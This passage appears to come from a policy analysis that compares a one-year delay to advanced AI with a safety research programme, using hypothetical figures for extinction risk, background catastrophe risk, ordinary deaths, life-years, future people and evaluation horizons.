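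Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk, and this is the most serious gap. Doctors can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but there will be only one transition to advanced AI. Gan therefore calculates how productive research would have to be for a government to keep two promises: that the monthly hazard never exceeds 0.0492 and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late.

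By the end of takeoff in Gan's scenario, the state hazard without any safety research would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research has to halve it almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The company has 30 months, because takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the government allows 12 more. If research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the 12-month limit. A government shouldn't promise both without better evidence of the true productivity, which this switching value doesn't estimate.

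### A year's delay against a research programme

The following example is illustrative. Its risk figures are hypothetical, and so is the share of deaths that AI could prevent. The world has 8 billion people, slightly fewer than the true figure. Advanced AI is about to arrive, and the transition carries a 10% risk of killing everyone. A one-year delay would cut the risk to 8.5%. A research programme that causes no delay would cut it to 9%. The government can choose only one. Counting only deaths at the transition, the expected deaths averted are

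delay: (10% − 8.5%) × 8 billion = 120 million

research: (10% − 9%) × 8 billion = 80 million

During the extra year, the world also faces a 0.2% background risk of an equally deadly catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. That adds 0.2% × 8 billion, or 16 million, expected deaths, so the delay's total falls to 104 million, which still ranks first.

This charge assumes that a good transition would have ended the background danger a year earlier. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a reason to expect this: superintelligence could prevent all further existential risks. If AI would leave the background danger unchanged, people would face it that year with or without the delay, so there should be no charge.

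Ordinary deaths are the other cost of waiting. StatisticsTimes (2025) gives UN estimates of 62.4 million deaths in 2024 and 63.1 million in 2025. Suppose about 62 million people die each year and a good transition would allow medicine to prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay then costs another 31 million lives:

delay: 120 − 16 − 31 = 73 million

research: 80 million

Research now leads because the two omitted costs together exceed the delay's original lead of 40 million. If we count only the background risk, the delay still leads by 104 million to 80 million, and if we count only the ordinary deaths, it leads by 89 million to 80 million, so an analyst who tested each omission separately would conclude that neither mattered.

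The subtraction also counts some people twice. Someone who dies of heart disease during the delay can't also die at the transition, and an immediate transition would prevent ordinary deaths only if it went well. Correcting for these overlaps gives about 77 million for the delay and 80 million for research. The uncorrected figures are simpler and give the same ranking, so the calculations below use them.

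### How close the ranking is

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they are.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the options tie | Delay leads if the true value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition risk after a delay | 8.5% | 8.41% | Lower |
| Transition risk after research | 9% | 9.09% | Higher |
| Background risk during the year | 0.2% | 0.11% | Lower |
| Share of ordinary deaths AI could prevent | 50% | 39% | Lower |

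An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in either transition risk would reverse the ranking. AI researchers disagree about the total risk by far more than that, so nobody can tell from these figures which option is better. The conclusion that the delay saves lives on balance is more secure, because it holds as long as the delay cuts the transition risk by more than 0.59 percentage points, and in the example the cut is 1.5 points.

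The perspective can also decide a ranking this close. Suppose a government counts only its own residents. Under both options, the expected deaths from a catastrophe shrink in proportion to the population counted, but ordinary deaths also depend on how old that population is. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year. In a country where that rate is below 0.6%, the delay would rank higher.

If the government can choose both options, their ranking matters much less. Suppose a delay removes 15% of whatever risk remains and research removes 10%. Together they cut the risk from 10% to 7.65%, which averts 188 million expected deaths. Subtracting the 47 million lives lost to the delay leaves 141 million, nearly twice as many as either option achieves alone.

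### If the research speeds AI up

Safety research might also make AI easier to sell and so bring the transition forward. If this adds back 0.2 percentage points of risk, the research cuts the risk to 9.2% instead of 9%. Its total then falls from 80 million to 64 million, and the delay, at 73 million, leads again.

The research now also changes the date of the transition, so the analyst should count the effects of that change as carefully as those of the delay. If a year of delay removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, 0.2 points corresponds to about seven weeks. Bringing AI forward by seven weeks also avoids about 2 million expected deaths from the background risk and 4 million ordinary deaths. Crediting the research with these raises its total to 70 million and cuts the delay's lead from 9 million to 3 million. On these assumptions, the research leads only if it brings AI forward by less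 than about five weeks.

### Counting years of life instead of deaths

The people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages. This version follows Bostrom in assuming that the average person has 40 years left. It also assumes that each person AI saves from an ordinary death would gain 10 years, and that there is no spillover.

| Effect, in billions of life-years | Delay | Research |
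|---|---|---|
| Lower transition risk | 4.80 | 3.20 |
| Background risk | −0.64 | 0 |
| An extra year before a catastrophe that still happens | 0.68 | 0 |
| Ordinary deaths | −0.31 | 0 |
| Total | 4.53 | 3.20 |

The third row is a benefit that a count of deaths can't include. If a failed transition comes a year later, the 8 billion people it kills each live another year. At a risk of 8.5%, the expected gain is 680 million life-years.

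Counting years of life instead of deaths puts the delay well ahead of research, unless the new medicine can greatly extend the lives of old people. To reverse the order, people saved from ordinary deaths would have to gain about 53 years each, which is more than the average person has left. That could happen if the medicine made old people young again. If it gave everyone the same number of further years, an ordinary death would take away as many years as a death in a catastrophe, and research would lead again once that number exceeded about 97.

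### Counting future people

Suppose the analyst also counts people who will be born only if humanity survives. In this example, every catastrophe causes extinction. The delay lowers the probability of extinction by 1.3 percentage points after subtracting the background risk, and research lowers it by 1 point. Ordinary deaths don't affect this comparison, because people go on having children. If each averted extinction allows F future lives, the two options tie when

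73 million + 1.3% × F = 80 million + 1% × F

Solving this gives F = 7 million ÷ 0.3%, or about 2.3 billion. Above that, the delay leads. At 10 billion future lives, the delay totals 203 million and research totals 180 million.

The switching value of 2.3 billion future lives is low. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts births in 2025 at 132 million, and at that rate 2.3 billion people would be born in less than 18 years. In the constant-risk model, even a 20% chance of extinction every century leaves far more than 2.3 billion future lives. If 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, as one population projection suggests, the delay leads even if a future life counts for only about 12% as much as a present one.

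This result depends on future lives being good on the whole. If they would be so bad that it would be better not to create them, a larger F would favour research, because research does less to prevent extinction. The analyst would then have to ask whether either option should count as a benefit.

### Stopping the count too early

Now suppose the transition would come near the end of year ten, and the delay would move it to the end of year eleven. The table shows expected deaths averted for three cut-off dates, excluding future people and spillover.

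| When counting stops | Delay | Research |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Just before the delayed transition | 753 million | 80 million |
| After both transitions | 73 million | 80 million |

With the earliest cut-off, neither option has any benefit, and research ranks last if its budget is the only cost counted. With the middle cut-off, the delay appears to avoid the whole 10% transition risk, or 800 million expected deaths, and only the 47 million deaths during the extra year count against it. The delay looks more than nine times as good as research because the count stops just before the delayed transition and its 8.5% risk. HM Treasury's standard ten-year horizon for regulations could cause almost the same error, since it would include the original transition but not the delayed one.
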